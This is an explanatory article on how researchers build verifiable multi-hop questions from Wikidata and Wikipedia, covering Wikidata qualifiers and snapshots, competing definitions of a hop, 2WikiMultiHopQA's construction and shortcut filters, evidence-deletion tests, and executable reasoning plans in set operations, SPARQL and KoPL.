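# Generating Verifiable Multi-Hop Questions from Wikidata and Wikipedia

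## Wikidata, Wikipedia and the links between them

Answering a multi-hop question requires combining several facts. People have written such questions by hand, but researchers also generate them with programs, often from the encyclopedia Wikipedia and the database Wikidata, both of which volunteers maintain. Wikidata, launched by the Wikimedia Foundation in 2012, is one of the largest open knowledge graphs, a type of database that stores facts as links between things.

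*Wikidata Search Traces* (Chenene, Rosas-Hinostroza and colleagues, 2026), a dataset for training AI systems to search Wikidata, includes a fairly elaborate question, slightly shortened here. A motor race ran on a street circuit in a season that also had an event in a Belgian province. The winner of the Belgian event came from the same branch of motorsport as the driver Jos Verstappen, and once won an award that Jackie Stewart had also won. How many laps long was the race on the street circuit? The answer is 78.

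This question was built backwards from the 1986 Monaco Grand Prix. A program searched Wikidata for facts that together fit only this race. Two were enough: the race took place at the Circuit de Monaco, and it was part of the 1986 Formula One World Championship. A language model then picked one of the names, "Circuit de Monaco", and replaced it with a description, "a street circuit used for auto racing". The 1986 season became the season with a certain Belgian race, that race became the one Nigel Mansell won at Spa-Francorchamps, and so on for ten rounds, counting the two starting facts as the first. The program allowed a swap only if the Monaco race was still the only match and every new condition was needed to rule out other answers. A language model turned the final web of 16 links into English, and another model checked the wording. The number of laps, 78, was already in Wikidata's record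 of the race.

### What a Wikidata record contains

Wikidata has a separate record, called an *item*, for each thing it covers, with an identifier that starts with Q. Albert Einstein is Q937 and the city of Ulm is Q3012. Programs need the identifiers because different things can share a name, such as Elvis Presley the singer (Q303) and his album of the same name (Q610926). A *property* is a type of link, with an identifier that starts with P, such as P19 for "place of birth". An item, a property and a value together make a *triple*, the smallest unit of fact in the graph. For example, the triple (Albert Einstein, place of birth, Ulm) is stored as (Q937, P19, Q3012).

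Here are three lines from the record of the Monaco race, the ones that matter for the question above.

| Property | Value | Kind of value |
|---|---|---|
| location | Circuit de Monaco | another item |
| part of | 1986 Formula One World Championship | another item |
| event distance | 78 laps | a number with a unit |

The first two values are items with their own records, so a program can follow them to further facts. The third leads no further, which makes it a convenient answer for a question.

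Editors can add *qualifiers* to a Wikidata statement, which are extra properties and values, very often dates or roles. Falquet and Aljalbout (2026), in *Understanding Wikidata Qualifiers*, give the example of two actors who married each other. The triple is (George C. Scott, spouse, Colleen Dewhurst), and qualifiers add that the marriage began in 1960 and ended in 1965. The couple married again in 1967, so the triple alone does not show which marriage it refers to. Some qualifiers limit where a statement holds. IBM's item lists a German web address as an official website, with a qualifier that restricts it to Germany. Without the qualifier, the statement would mean that the German page is the company's official site everywhere.

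Falquet and Aljalbout found qualifiers on about 20% of 1.62 billion Wikidata statements in January 2025. Shen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *FactNet*, found them on 36% of 1.7 billion statements in November 2025. Wikidata grew by only about 75 million statements in between, so the two teams probably used different counting rules. By either estimate, a generator that ignores qualifiers loses context for hundreds of millions of statements.

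A property can also have several values. Alabama's item, for example, gave its area as 135,765, roughly 134,000 and roughly 131,365 square kilometres (*Wiki-Quantities and Wiki-Measurements*, 2025). Editors give each statement a *rank*: preferred for the best or most current value, normal by default, and deprecated for a value known to be wrong. Cortés, Ehrlinger and colleagues (2026) point out in *WiDiff* that ranks let Wikidata keep facts that used to be true alongside current ones. A question generator has to choose which of these statements to use. The search functions that Chenene and colleagues built return the preferred statements if there are any, and otherwise everything that editors have not deprecated. If all three of Alabama's areas have normal rank, these functions return all three.

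Finally, a statement can have *references*, which name its source. Shen and colleagues found that 72% of statements had at least one. The quality of references varies, and some show only that the fact was copied from a Wikipedia edition. *SQuIREL* (Nwachukwu, Meroño-Peñuela and Brandão, 2026), a method for measuring how richly Wikidata describes an item, excludes these because they violate Wikidata's sourcing policy. If a fact was copied this way, finding it in both Wikidata and Wikipedia does not independently confirm it.

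Nwachukwu and colleagues explain that Wikidata stores a fact of this kind in two forms: as a direct triple, and through an intermediate record called a statement node, which also links to the qualifiers and references. Direct triples are much easier to chain together, but they omit the dates and sources.

To get facts out, a program uses *SPARQL*, the standard query language for graphs like this one. With readable names in place of the identifiers, the query for the Monaco race looks roughly like this:

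```
SELECT ?race WHERE {
  ?race  location  Circuit_de_Monaco .
  ?race  part_of   1986_Formula_One_World_Championship .
}
```

This query finds everything located at the Circuit de Monaco that is also part of the 1986 championship. Each line in the middle is a triple with a gap in it, and `?race` stands for whatever fills the gap in both lines. Real queries use codes instead of names. For example, a query for items whose "instance of" (P31) is "human" (Q5) and whose "occupation" (P106) is "writer" (Q36180) returns every writer in Wikidata. Returning every match is useful for question generation because it immediately reveals any second match.

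### Size, and why researchers freeze a copy

Wikidata had more than 120 million items in August 2025, according to Cortés and colleagues, and people and bots make between 300 and 1,100 edits to it every minute. Some edits record news, some fix mistakes and some are vandalism. The same query can therefore return one answer today and another next week without notice. Researchers avoid this by using a *snapshot*, a dated, frozen copy, so that anyone who runs the same query on the same copy gets the same result.

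Snapshots used for question generation are often much smaller than Wikidata as a whole. Chenene and colleagues used one from February 2026 with about 48 million items and 262 million facts linking them. Wikidata has 1.7 billion statements, but part of the difference arises because they count only links between items, which excludes dates, numbers and catalogue codes. Missing scholarly literature must account for another part. About a third of Wikidata's items are records of academic articles, according to *Wikidata Graph Split and how we address major challenges* (Bluerasberry, 2026), an opinion piece by a Wikimedia contributor. On 20 January 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation finished moving these records from the main public query service to a separate one. The property "cites work", which links one publication to another, had 303 million statements in January 2025 by Falquet and Aljalbout's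 count. That is more than all the facts in the February snapshot, so many of the citations must be missing from it. Even without the articles, Wikidata should have some 80 million items, so the snapshot must leave out other items too.

"The only race that fits" therefore means "the only race that fits among these 48 million items". This is not a defect in the dataset.

### An article for the item, and a sentence for the fact

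Wikidata and Wikipedia cover many of the same subjects, and *sitelinks* connect them. A sitelink is an entry on a Wikidata item that points to the article on the same subject in a particular Wikipedia edition. For example, Einstein's item has a sitelink to the English article "Albert Einstein". Sitelinks provide *entity-level alignment*, which means a program can look up which article goes with which item.

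*Fact-level alignment* is a stronger condition, which requires the article's text to contain the fact in the triple. In an example from *Construction of Paired Knowledge Graph-Text Datasets Informed by Cyclic Evaluation* (2023), Einstein's article has a sentence that gives Ulm as his birthplace, and his Wikidata item has the matching triple.

A sitelink between a Wikidata item and a Wikipedia article does not guarantee that the article states the item's facts. *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) reprints the opening summary of the article on John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter. The summary names his parents, so it supports the triple (7th Earl, father, 6th Earl), but it does not give his place of birth. If an editor added a birthplace to his Wikidata item, the sitelink would not change and a query would return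 an answer to "Where was the 7th Earl born?", but a solver could not find that answer in the summary.

Shen and colleagues measured how often Wikidata facts also appear in Wikipedia, using copies of Wikidata and 316 Wikipedia editions from November 2025. For each fact, their program searched the sentences, infobox and tables of the subject's article for the value. Among facts whose subject had an article, it found a match for 79% in languages with plentiful text and 36% in languages with little text. These rates are too low, because the program misses facts worded in ways it cannot recognise. The team estimates its false-negative rate at about 24%, with the most misses among dates and relationships such as "spouse", which are common links in multi-hop questions. Some matches are also wrong, about 8% in a human check. The 79% figure is therefore not a reliable measure of how much of Wikidata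 English Wikipedia contains, but the gap between the two is real, and it is large outside the major languages.

This matters most when the question comes from Wikidata and the solver reads only Wikipedia. In *DEEPAMBIGQA*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2025) use a program to compute the correct answers from Wikidata, then have language models search a copy of Wikipedia dated 20 August 2025. One of their examples is about which actors in the film *Heat* have won an Academy Award. If Wikidata lists an award-winning cast member whom no Wikipedia article connects with the film, a model that reads everything perfectly still misses that name and loses the point. The solvers that Chenene and colleagues study query the graph directly, so they avoid this problem.

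When building their dataset, Ho and colleagues used only the opening summaries of articles, and they kept a two-step question only if the first summary mentioned the linking entity and the second mentioned the answer. Their question about the paternal grandfather of the 7th Earl passes because the 7th Earl's summary names the 6th Earl and the 6th Earl's summary names the 5th. This rule excludes facts that appear only further down an article. It can also admit questions that the summaries don't support, since a name can appear in a summary for some reason other than the relation in the triple.

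### Why generate questions, and what "verifiable" means

One reason to generate multi-hop questions automatically is cost, since people find them very difficult to annotate. Ji and colleagues built their program mainly because existing test sets rarely combined ambiguous names with several steps of reasoning, but they also point out that it saves much of the expense of human annotation.

The answers are also easier to get right by machine, at least when there are many. To answer another of the paper's questions, "Which directors have worked with Saoirse Ronan on two or more films?", the program finds Ronan's films and the director of each, groups the films by director, and keeps the directors with at least two. The answers are Joe Wright, Greta Gerwig and Wes Anderson. A person could do this for one actress in a few minutes, but the questions in the half of the dataset without ambiguous names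 involve 463 entities each on average, and at that scale people miss things.

Question sets need to be renewed because facts change and because published questions can end up in the training text of later models, which may then answer correctly from memory. Chenene and colleagues include little-known entities among their starting points partly to reduce this reliance on memory. Researchers who generate questions with a program can rerun old plans on a newer snapshot or start from new entities, without paying annotators again as they would for hand-written questions.

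Ji and colleagues call their generated questions "verifiable", a common word in this literature. Provisionally, a question is verifiable if its answer can be recomputed from stated facts, so that anyone applying the same operations to the same snapshot should get the same result. This is a fairly modest property. For example, the 1986 Formula One season also had races on street circuits in Detroit and Adelaide, and both fit the wording of the Monaco question. The program found only Monaco, so the snapshot must either lack some fact that would have let the other two in or record it under a different property. By the provisional definition, 78 laps is still a verifiable answer, because the same query on the February 2026 snapshot will produce it again.

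## When a question needs more than one step

Running the Monaco query again shows that the answer follows from the facts, but it doesn't show how many steps a solver must take to reach it. Researchers call each step a *hop* but disagree on what counts as one. Mavi, Jangra and Jatowt (2022), in *A Survey on Multi-hop Question Answering and Generation*, call the definition "ambiguous in itself".

### Links, articles and operations

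In a knowledge graph, a hop is a move from one entity to another along one relation. *Relation-Aware Question Answering for Heterogeneous Knowledge Graphs* (2023) uses this definition and counts hops from an entity named in the question to the answer.

Researchers who work with text usually count a question's steps by the number of documents needed to answer it. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HOTPOTQA*, collected 113,000 questions that require several supporting documents. Yadav, Nalawade and colleagues (2025), in *Hop, Skip, and Overthink*, count one hop for each different document a model uses, however much it takes from each. A programmer who writes a plan for answering the question counts operations instead, such as looking up a date or subtracting one number from another.

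In a simple chain, the numbers of links, articles and lookups are equal. *2WikiMultiHopQA*, the dataset that Ho and colleagues published in 2020, includes the question "Who is the founder of the company that distributed La La Land film?" It rests on the triples (La La Land, distributor, Summit Entertainment) and (Summit Entertainment, founded by, Bernd Eichinger), so it has two links and takes two articles and two lookups to answer.

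They differ on another question from the dataset, "Who lived longer, Theodor Haecker or Harry Vaughan Watkins?" Haecker lived from June 1879 to April 1945 and Watkins from September 1875 to May 1945, so Watkins lived longer, by nearly four years.

| What to count | Founder of the distributor | Who lived longer |
|---|---|---|
| Links between entities | 2 | 0 |
| Triples | 2 | 4 |
| Articles to read | 2 | 2 |
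| Operations | 2 | 7 |

The seven operations are four lookups, two subtractions and a comparison. The number of links is zero because a date is not an entity, so the question has zero hops by the strict graph definition. It has two hops if each document counts as one. The label "two-hop" is therefore unclear unless its author says what counts as a hop.

Two careful counts of the steps in one question can differ. For *HopRefusalBench*, Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026) built chains of one to four links between Wikipedia pages, then added an unanswerable step to each to test whether models notice it. By their count of reasoning steps, the same questions have two to five. A language model then condensed each chain into a short question. Condensing can lose a link, so the team recounted the links that the final wording still expressed. Counting a model's searches can't replace this recount, because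 a single search can turn up two facts or none.

### Chains, comparisons, intersections and aggregations

Questions also differ in how their steps fit together. In a *chain*, each step depends on the result of the one before. For example, finding the founder of La La Land's distributor requires first finding out that the distributor was Summit Entertainment. Summit is the *bridge entity*, which the question describes but does not name.

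The steps of a *comparison* are independent until the final one. A solver can look up Haecker's and Watkins's dates in either order or at the same time.

An *intersection* puts several conditions on the same unknown. Mavi and colleagues give the example of asking who has won both a Nobel prize and an Olympic medal. Many people have won one or the other, but only Philip Noel-Baker has won both. The two-line Monaco query is also an intersection, because it matches races that were both held at the circuit and part of the 1986 championship. The answer to an intersection can be one link away from everything the question names, even though the solver needs at least two facts.

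An *aggregation* computes something over a whole group. *MARS* (Srivastava, Vollmers et al., 2026) gives the example "How many people live in cities in the vicinity of the Nile?" Answering it takes three steps: find the cities, look up each population, and add them up. The number of facts needed depends on how many cities there are, which the question doesn't indicate. Srivastava and colleagues argue that language models aggregate unreliably when they reason directly over many retrieved triples, which is a good reason to have them write a SPARQL query instead.

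Many generated questions combine these shapes. The full Monaco question, for example, is an intersection with chains of description in place of the names.

Hop counts capture little of this. Srivastava and colleagues counted hops in the test queries of three Wikidata benchmarks and found that 66% to 76% of the queries in each had just one. Only 18 of the 5,133 queries had three or more, and 17 of those came from QALD-10. About 70% of QALD-10's queries have a single hop, but the team considers it the hardest of the three because it also requires aggregations and nested queries.

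Their own system could find the facts it needed and still fail at the last operation. When asked whether Messi or Ronaldo is older, it returned both players' birth dates without choosing between them. When asked whether more than 100 million people speak Japanese, it returned 128,000,000 instead of "yes". A count of links leaves out this last operation, so it can miss part of what makes a question difficult.

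### How 2WikiMultiHopQA builds its questions

2WikiMultiHopQA was an early example of a dataset that combined Wikidata and Wikipedia. Its triples and answers came from Wikidata, and solvers had to find them in text from Wikipedia. The dataset has 192,606 questions of four types.

| Type | Example | Articles needed | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Who was born first, Albert Einstein or Abraham Lincoln? | 2 | 57,989 |
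| Compositional | Who is the founder of the company that distributed La La Land film? | 2 | 86,979 |
| Inference | Who is the maternal grandfather of Abraham Lincoln? | 2 | 7,478 |
| Bridge-comparison | Which movie has the director born first, La La Land or Tenet? | 4 | 40,160 |

Compositional and inference questions both chain two links, but an inference question expresses both links in one word or phrase. Lincoln's mother was Nancy Hanks Lincoln and her father was James Hanks, so a program can apply the rule that a mother's father is a maternal grandfather and ask who Lincoln's maternal grandfather was. The question sounds natural and doesn't mention his mother.

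The team took candidate rules from the output of AMIE, a program that looks for regularities in knowledge graphs. They checked the rules by hand against Wikidata's properties and ended up with 28. For example, one rule says that the father of a person's father is that person's grandfather, and another says that the mother of a person's spouse is that person's mother-in-law.

A logically sound rule can still produce a question with more than one answer. Everyone has one paternal grandfather, but "Who is the grandchild of Dambar Shah?", another question in the dataset, has a single answer only if this 17th-century king of Gorkha had just one grandchild. Ho and colleagues used Wikidata to remove many inference questions with more than one possible answer, which helps explain why so few are left. This filter depends on Wikidata being complete, so the question stays in if a second grandchild isn't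 listed.

The wording came from *templates*, sentences with blanks for the names. For comparison questions, the team took 17,456 questions from HotpotQA's training data and used software to replace the names with labels such as "person". They used these to write templates by hand for the 50 most popular kinds of entity in Wikipedia, and discarded any that would produce a question with only one real step. They adapted the comparison templates for bridge-comparison questions and wrote the chain templates from scratch.

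More links did not make these questions harder for later models. Yadav and colleagues sampled 240 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, a dataset that joins single-step questions into longer ones, and annotated the reasoning of six models. On bridge-comparison questions, which need four articles, the models took exactly the right steps 94% to 100% of the time. On inference questions, the best two did so 50% to 55% of the time. A bridge-comparison question spells out all its links, but in an inference question the solver has to work out that there is a middle person.

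### Four conditions on the text

The previous section's two conditions on article summaries only make a question answerable from the text. Ho and colleagues added two more so that answering it requires both articles. Suppose the chain runs from an entity *e* through a bridge entity *e1* to the answer *e2*. In the question about the paternal grandfather of the 7th Earl of Exeter, *e* is the 7th Earl, *e1* is the 6th and *e2* is the 5th. The four conditions are as follows.

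| Condition | What it blocks, in the Earl's case |
|---|---|
| The summary of *e* must mention *e1* | A 7th Earl's summary that never names his father, so that nothing leads to the second article |
| The summary of *e1* must mention *e2* | A 6th Earl's summary that never names his own father, so that the answer is missing |
| The summary of *e* must not contain *e2* | A 7th Earl's summary that calls him "grandson of the 5th Earl", which gives the answer away at once |
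| The summary of *e1* must not contain *e* | A 6th Earl's summary that calls him "son of the 5th Earl and father of the 7th", which puts both links in one place |

The team gave the solver the two articles mixed with eight others that resembled the question and described the same kinds of entity, so that the solver could not simply pick the only article about a nobleman. For bridge-comparison questions, the team added six articles to the four real ones. The four conditions apply only to the articles on the chain, so they don't prevent one of the extra articles from stating the answer.

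### Shortcuts

A *shortcut* is a way to reach the right answer without taking every step the question was meant to require. Mavi and colleagues' survey formally defines a question as multi-hop if some set of two or more *contexts*, which can be sentences, documents or graph entities, together implies the answer. This definition allows shortcuts, because if one document is enough by itself, that document plus any irrelevant one also meets it. To rule them out, the definition would have to add that no single context is enough, a condition the survey includes in its advice on building datasets. Its example is the question of who was president of the United States in the year the Second World War began. Answering it as intended takes one text for the year and another for the president, but a single text saying that Roosevelt was president when war broke out would be enough.

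Clues can also let a solver skip a step. Without the 6th Earl's article, for example, a solver can still guess that the 7th Earl's grandfather was the 5th Earl. A model may also remember the answer. Fixed wording adds more clues. *Opening the Black Box*, a 2026 survey of how language models reason, describes models that treated arithmetic operations as if their order didn't matter. They did well on examples from a fixed template, but their performance collapsed when the order of the premises changed.

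Ho and colleagues tested their dataset for shortcuts with a *single-hop model*, which looks for the answer in one article at a time and never combines two. The model was based on BERT, a 2018 language model. They split the data into five parts and tested the model on each part after training it on the other four. It solved 154,878 of the 192,606 questions, about 80%, and these became the "train-medium" part of the training data. The team divided the other 37,728 equally into a harder training set, a development set and a test set.

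Some of the 80% was luck, because comparison and bridge-comparison questions make up about half the dataset and have only two possible answers (yes or no, or one of two names). Random guessing would get half of these right, which is about a quarter of the whole dataset. The model therefore got more than half of all questions right by some other means, without combining two articles.

The paper describes the pipeline as one that "guarantees the multi-hop steps", but this holds only in the graph, where every chain question rests on two triples. A solver can use anything in the text that points to the answer. Rules about which names may appear where can block a few routes the designers anticipated, but a trained model can still learn to use others. The filter that Ho and colleagues applied afterwards probably did more than the four conditions to make the test questions demanding, although it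 removed only the questions that one model could solve.

A single-hop model scored 8.7 points lower on 2WikiMultiHopQA than on HotpotQA in F1, a measure of overlap between the given answer and the correct one, while human scores were comparable on the two datasets. Ho and colleagues concluded that many of their questions require several steps, which was reasonable in 2020. By 2025, most of the models that Yadav and colleagues tested took exactly the right steps on about 80% of their 2WikiMultiHopQA sample and answered almost all of the questions correctly.

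### Deleting the evidence for a step

A model can write out both steps of a question without needing both to answer it. *REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by removing evidence. It gave three current models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max) a question with all its text, then removed the passage that supports one step and asked again. If the step was necessary, the model should fail the second time.

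Their measure, the *Behavioral Necessity Rate* (BNR), is the share of a question's steps whose removal makes a model answer wrongly, averaged over the questions the model gets right with the full text. A three-step question scores two thirds if removing either of two steps makes the answer wrong but removing the third does not. As a control, the team also deleted a similar amount of unrelated text.

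| Dataset | BNR | Accuracy, all text | Unrelated text deleted | One step deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 16.6% | 81.2% | 81.5% | 69.7% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 17.0% | 88.6% | 89.1% | 74.5% |
| MuSiQue | 27.4% | 87.4% | 87.3% | 65.4% |

On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the models kept the right answer after 83% of the deletions. Guessing explains part of this, because a solver who has lost one of two birth dates can still pick the right person half the time. If the sample of 300 questions had the same mix of types as the dataset, a solver whose only shortcut was guessing would have a BNR of about 75%, and the models were far below that.

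Tao and colleagues then rebuilt 790 MuSiQue questions to close the shortcuts. In their illustration, the solver has to find the museum that displays a manuscript written by a certain man's son. The rebuilding has three parts:

- They replaced the real names with invented ones, so that the man became Evan Hale and the manuscript *Winter Letters*. No model can remember where *Winter Letters* is on display.
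- They split some facts in two. One sentence lists the manuscript as entry E7 in an exhibition catalogue, and another gives Harbor Museum as the venue for entry E7.
- They added competing facts that lead all the way to a wrong answer. Evan's nephew also wrote a manuscript, *Cedar Pages*, and it is on display at West Museum.

The nephew matters most for the intended chain. If the text mentions only one manuscript in one museum, a solver can answer "Harbor Museum" without knowing who wrote it, but with two manuscripts in two museums, the solver has to find out which author was the son. The team required at least one complete false path for every step and added the new sentences to the existing passages.

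BNR rose from 27.4% to 94.4% on average. The models still answered 68.5% to 83.5% of the rebuilt questions correctly, and about two thirds of their wrong answers exactly matched a planted alternative. Deleting unrelated text did little harm, so the models were not thrown off by missing paragraphs alone. Two people checked 100 of the questions, with a third to settle disagreements, and found errors in two, both involving a pronoun that pointed to the wrong person.

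The team also tested the parts separately on 73 questions. BNR was 23% for the original questions, 58% with new names and split facts, and 91% with competing paths added as well. The final step alone can explain much of the 58%. An invented answer appears in the text only where the team put it, so deleting the passage for the final step should nearly always make the question unanswerable. With this mix of two-, three- and four-step questions, that effect alone would give a BNR of around 41%. The competing paths therefore did most to make the earlier steps necessary. They also reduced accuracy far more for older models than for current ones. GPT-4o answered 71% of the original questions correctly and 16% of the fully rebuilt versions, while the average for the three current models fell from 95% to 83%.

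The same method separated models more clearly on long documents. On 216 questions hidden in texts of up to 575,000 tokens, 16 models scored from 26% to 83%, with Claude Opus 5 highest. The same models scored between 58% and 72% on the benchmark that supplied the documents.

A program can't check this question against Wikidata, because Evan Hale has no Wikidata item and the answer "Harbor Museum" is correct only inside the text that Tao and colleagues wrote. A generator that uses real entities has to find distractors like the nephew in the graph, by choosing chains where a similar relation leads to a different answer and making sure the solver will come across both.

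Deletion also shows only that a model relies on a piece of text, and Tao and colleagues note that it doesn't show what the model does with that text internally. *XHotpotQA* (2026), a benchmark whose questions and documents can be in different languages, gives the same caution about a related test, which compares a model's score when given both supporting paragraphs to its best score when given one or neither.

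Asking a model for the intermediate answer doesn't reliably show whether it skipped a step, either. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026), models sometimes answered a two-step question correctly but failed when asked the first step on its own. When the researchers traced which parts of the text had influenced the correct answers, they found that the document for the first step had still contributed.

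## Reasoning plans that can be run on the graph

It is rarely clear from a question's wording exactly which steps are needed to answer it, which is one reason researchers count its hops differently. A generator can avoid part of this problem by choosing the steps before writing the question. It first builds a *plan*, a sequence of operations that a program can run on the graph. Each operation takes sets of entities, or a single entity at the start, and returns a new set for a later operation to use. The set that the last operation returns is the answer.

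A plan records the steps the designers intended, so anyone can count them and look at the result of each one, though it doesn't prevent shortcuts.

### Seven operations on sets

Ji and colleagues build their plans from seven operations, and their questions take two to eight steps. They describe the operations in words, and the formulas below restate them in set notation. R(x) is the set of entities that the relation R connects to x. If R is "cast member" and x is Tom Hanks, R(x) is the set of films he appears in.

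| Operation | What it returns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic(x, R) | R(x) | Tom Hanks's films |
| Join(S, R) | { y : y ∈ R(x) for some x ∈ S } | the directors of those films |
| Filter(S, c) | { x ∈ S : x meets condition c } | the directors among them who have won an Academy Award |
| Union(S, T) | { x : x ∈ S or x ∈ T } | films that Christopher Nolan directed or Hans Zimmer scored |
| Intersection(S, T) | { x : x ∈ S and x ∈ T } | films that Nolan directed and Zimmer scored |
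| Difference(S, T) | { x : x ∈ S and x ∉ T } | Nolan's films that Zimmer did not score |
| GroupBy(S, R) | { (y, n) : y ∈ Join(S, R), and n is the number of x ∈ S with y ∈ R(x) } | each director of a Hanks film, with the number of Hanks films they made |

Atomic and Join fetch new entities, and the other operations select, combine or count the results of earlier steps. Filter may still have to query the graph, for example to check whether a director has won an award.

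The GroupBy formula refers back to the films because Join returns a set, which holds each director only once, however many of the films they made. Counting names in that set would give 1 for every director, so the program has to keep track of which films led to which director.

The order of the steps matters too. One plan that Ji and colleagues use as an example starts with the films Nolan directed and the films Zimmer scored, intersects the two sets, and then joins the result to the actors. Florence Pugh isn't among them. She was in Nolan's *Oppenheimer*, which Ludwig Göransson scored, and in *Dune: Part Two*, which Zimmer scored but Denis Villeneuve directed. If the plan joined each set of films to its actors first and intersected afterwards, she would be in the answer. In general,

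Join(S ∩ T, R) ⊆ Join(S, R) ∩ Join(T, R).

The left side contains the actors from films that both men worked on. The right side also contains actors who worked with each man in different films.

### Which steps can follow which

Combining these operations at random would produce many meaningless plans, such as a search for the director of a director. Ji and colleagues prevent this with a *schema*, a list of entity types and the relations that connect them, taken from Wikidata's definitions. In the film domain, the types include actor, director and film. "Cast member" connects actors with films, and "directed by" connects directors with films. A plan that starts from an actor can therefore move to films, and from there to directors or other actors.

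The types can overlap. For example, the dataset includes the question "Which films were directed by one of the cast members of City of God?" The plan goes from the film to its cast, and then to the films those people directed, so the schema has to let the same person be an actor in one step and a director in the next.

Other rules apply to whole plans. For example, a plan can't take the union of a set of actors and a set of films, or take several unions in a row, and the team discards any plan whose final answer is empty.

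A plan can follow all these rules and still be pointless, so the team has a language model, GPT-5-mini, judge each *template*, which is a plan with blanks for the names and values. The instructions include good and bad examples. Finding the science fiction films that a given director released after a given year is acceptable, but finding all directors born in 1900 is too broad. Another bad example collects nominees for an award, keeps the young ones, and then looks for recent albums, with no step that connects the nominees to any albums. A strict schema should catch this error without a language model, because the missing step is a Join.

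### A plan run step by step

The plan for "Which directors have worked with Saoirse Ronan on two or more films?" has four steps. It gives the following results for Ronan's 32 films through the end of 2024, including cameos and voice roles.

| Step | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | films = Atomic(Saoirse Ronan, cast member) | 32 films |
| 2 | directors = Join(films, directed by) | 30 directors |
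| 3 | counts = GroupBy(films, directed by) | the 30 directors, each with a number of films |
| 4 | Filter(counts, count ≥ 2) | 3 directors |

The films have 33 links to their directors because *Loving Vincent* had two directors. Three people have two links each, so there are 30 different names.

| Director | Films with Ronan | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Joe Wright | *Atonement*, *Hanna* | 2 |
| Greta Gerwig | *Lady Bird*, *Little Women* | 2 |
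| Wes Anderson | *The Grand Budapest Hotel*, *The French Dispatch* | 2 |
| Peter Jackson | *The Lovely Bones* | 1 |
| Neil Jordan | *Byzantium* | 1 |
| Dorota Kobiela | *Loving Vincent* | 1 |
| Hugh Welchman | *Loving Vincent* | 1 |
| 23 others | one film each | 1 |

The last filter keeps the first three rows, so the answer is {Joe Wright, Greta Gerwig, Wes Anderson}.

Wikidata's list of Ronan's films may differ a little from this one, partly because it has a separate property for voice actors. Leaving out her voice roles wouldn't change the answer, since no director of those films worked with her twice. However, the plan could miss Anderson, because Ronan has only a cameo in *The French Dispatch* and Wikidata might not list her in its cast. It would then return two names.

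The filter has to be "count ≥ 2". With "count > 2", the plan would return nothing, because no director has made three films with Ronan. The generator would then discard the question, so the error would do little harm in this case.

A wrong symbol does more harm when the plan still returns an answer. Another question in the dataset is which actors have appeared in at least three Quentin Tarantino feature films. With "count > 3", the plan would still return Samuel L. Jackson but would omit Uma Thurman, whose three films are *Pulp Fiction* and the two volumes of *Kill Bill*. The shorter list would look reasonable, and nothing in the run would reveal the mistake.

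Even with the right symbol, the count depends on how the graph divides things up. GPT-5 answered the Tarantino question with two lists, and Thurman was missing from the one that treated *Kill Bill* as a single film. A plan gives only one answer, because it counts however many separate film records the snapshot has.

A later snapshot may give a longer answer. Ronan is due to play Linda McCartney in Sam Mendes's four 2028 films about the Beatles. If she is in the cast of at least two, the same plan will add Mendes to the answer.

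Ji and colleagues also reuse a plan to handle ambiguous names, running it as a separate branch for each entity the name could mean. *City of God*, for example, is the title of a 2002 Brazilian film and a 2011 Indian film. The program found two films directed by cast members of the Brazilian film and four directed by cast members of the Indian one. Questions with an ambiguous name have 3.3 branches on average.

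### SPARQL queries

The same question can be written as a single SPARQL query, again with readable names in place of the identifiers:

```
SELECT ?director WHERE {
  ?film  cast_member  Saoirse_Ronan .
  ?film  director     ?director .
}
GROUP BY ?director
HAVING (COUNT(DISTINCT ?film) >= 2)
```

The query specifies the facts that must all be true and leaves the order of execution to the database. It is compact, and any Wikidata query service can run it. But it has no named intermediate results, so if the answer looks wrong, someone has to break the query into parts to find out whether the error is in the films, the directors or the counts.

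### KQA Pro's programs

*KQA Pro* (Cao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) introduces KoPL, a programming language with 27 functions, designed to make the reasoning steps visible. Each of the dataset's 117,970 questions has both a KoPL program and a SPARQL query. The programs run on a small, dense part of Wikidata with 16,960 entities, including 3,000 that the team added because they share a name with another entity.

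This program finds the team that drafted the basketball player LeBron James:

```
Find(LeBron James)
Relate(drafted by, forward)
FilterConcept(team)
QueryName()
```

`Find` returns everything with that name, `Relate` follows a relation, `FilterConcept` keeps only entities of a given type, and `QueryName` returns the name of the result, Cleveland Cavaliers. With "forward", `Relate` goes from the subject of a triple to its object. The paper's version of this example has "backward", which contradicts the paper's own definition. As written, that program would look for players whom LeBron James had drafted and find none.

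A KoPL program always returns a single value, such as a name, number, date, or yes/no answer. `SelectBetween` compares an attribute of two entities and returns the name of the one with the greater or smaller value, so it can find which of two people was born first. But KoPL has no function for subtraction, so it can't compute which of them lived longer.

It can't express the Ronan question either. `Relate` accepts only one entity at a time, so the program couldn't continue after finding the 32 films. It also has no function that counts by group. The seven operations of Ji and colleagues handle large sets better.

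KoPL's main advantage is that it can use qualifiers, the extra details on a Wikidata statement, such as dates and roles. The triple (LeBron James, drafted by, Cleveland Cavaliers) has the qualifier "point in time: 2003", and the function `QueryRelationQualifier` returns that year. Other functions use a qualifier as a condition. For example, `QueryAttrUnderCondition(population, point in time, 2019)` returns a city's population in 2019. Doing the same in SPARQL required adding nodes like Wikidata's statement nodes to the graph.

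Cao and colleagues kept only questions with a single answer, and would have lost many good ones without qualifiers. Akron has a different population for each year on record, so the program drops "What is the population of Akron?" but can keep the question if it specifies 2010. None of DeepAmbigQAGen's seven operations is designed for qualifiers, and Ji and colleagues list ambiguity about time among the things their questions don't yet cover.

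To build a question, the generator picks a question type and a target entity, then facts that describe the target. It assembles a KoPL program, a SPARQL query and a stiff but precise English sentence in parallel from matching pieces. One such sentence is "Who is the basketball player whose height is equal to 206 centimetres?" Because the pieces match, the KoPL program and the sentence agree unless a piece contains an error.

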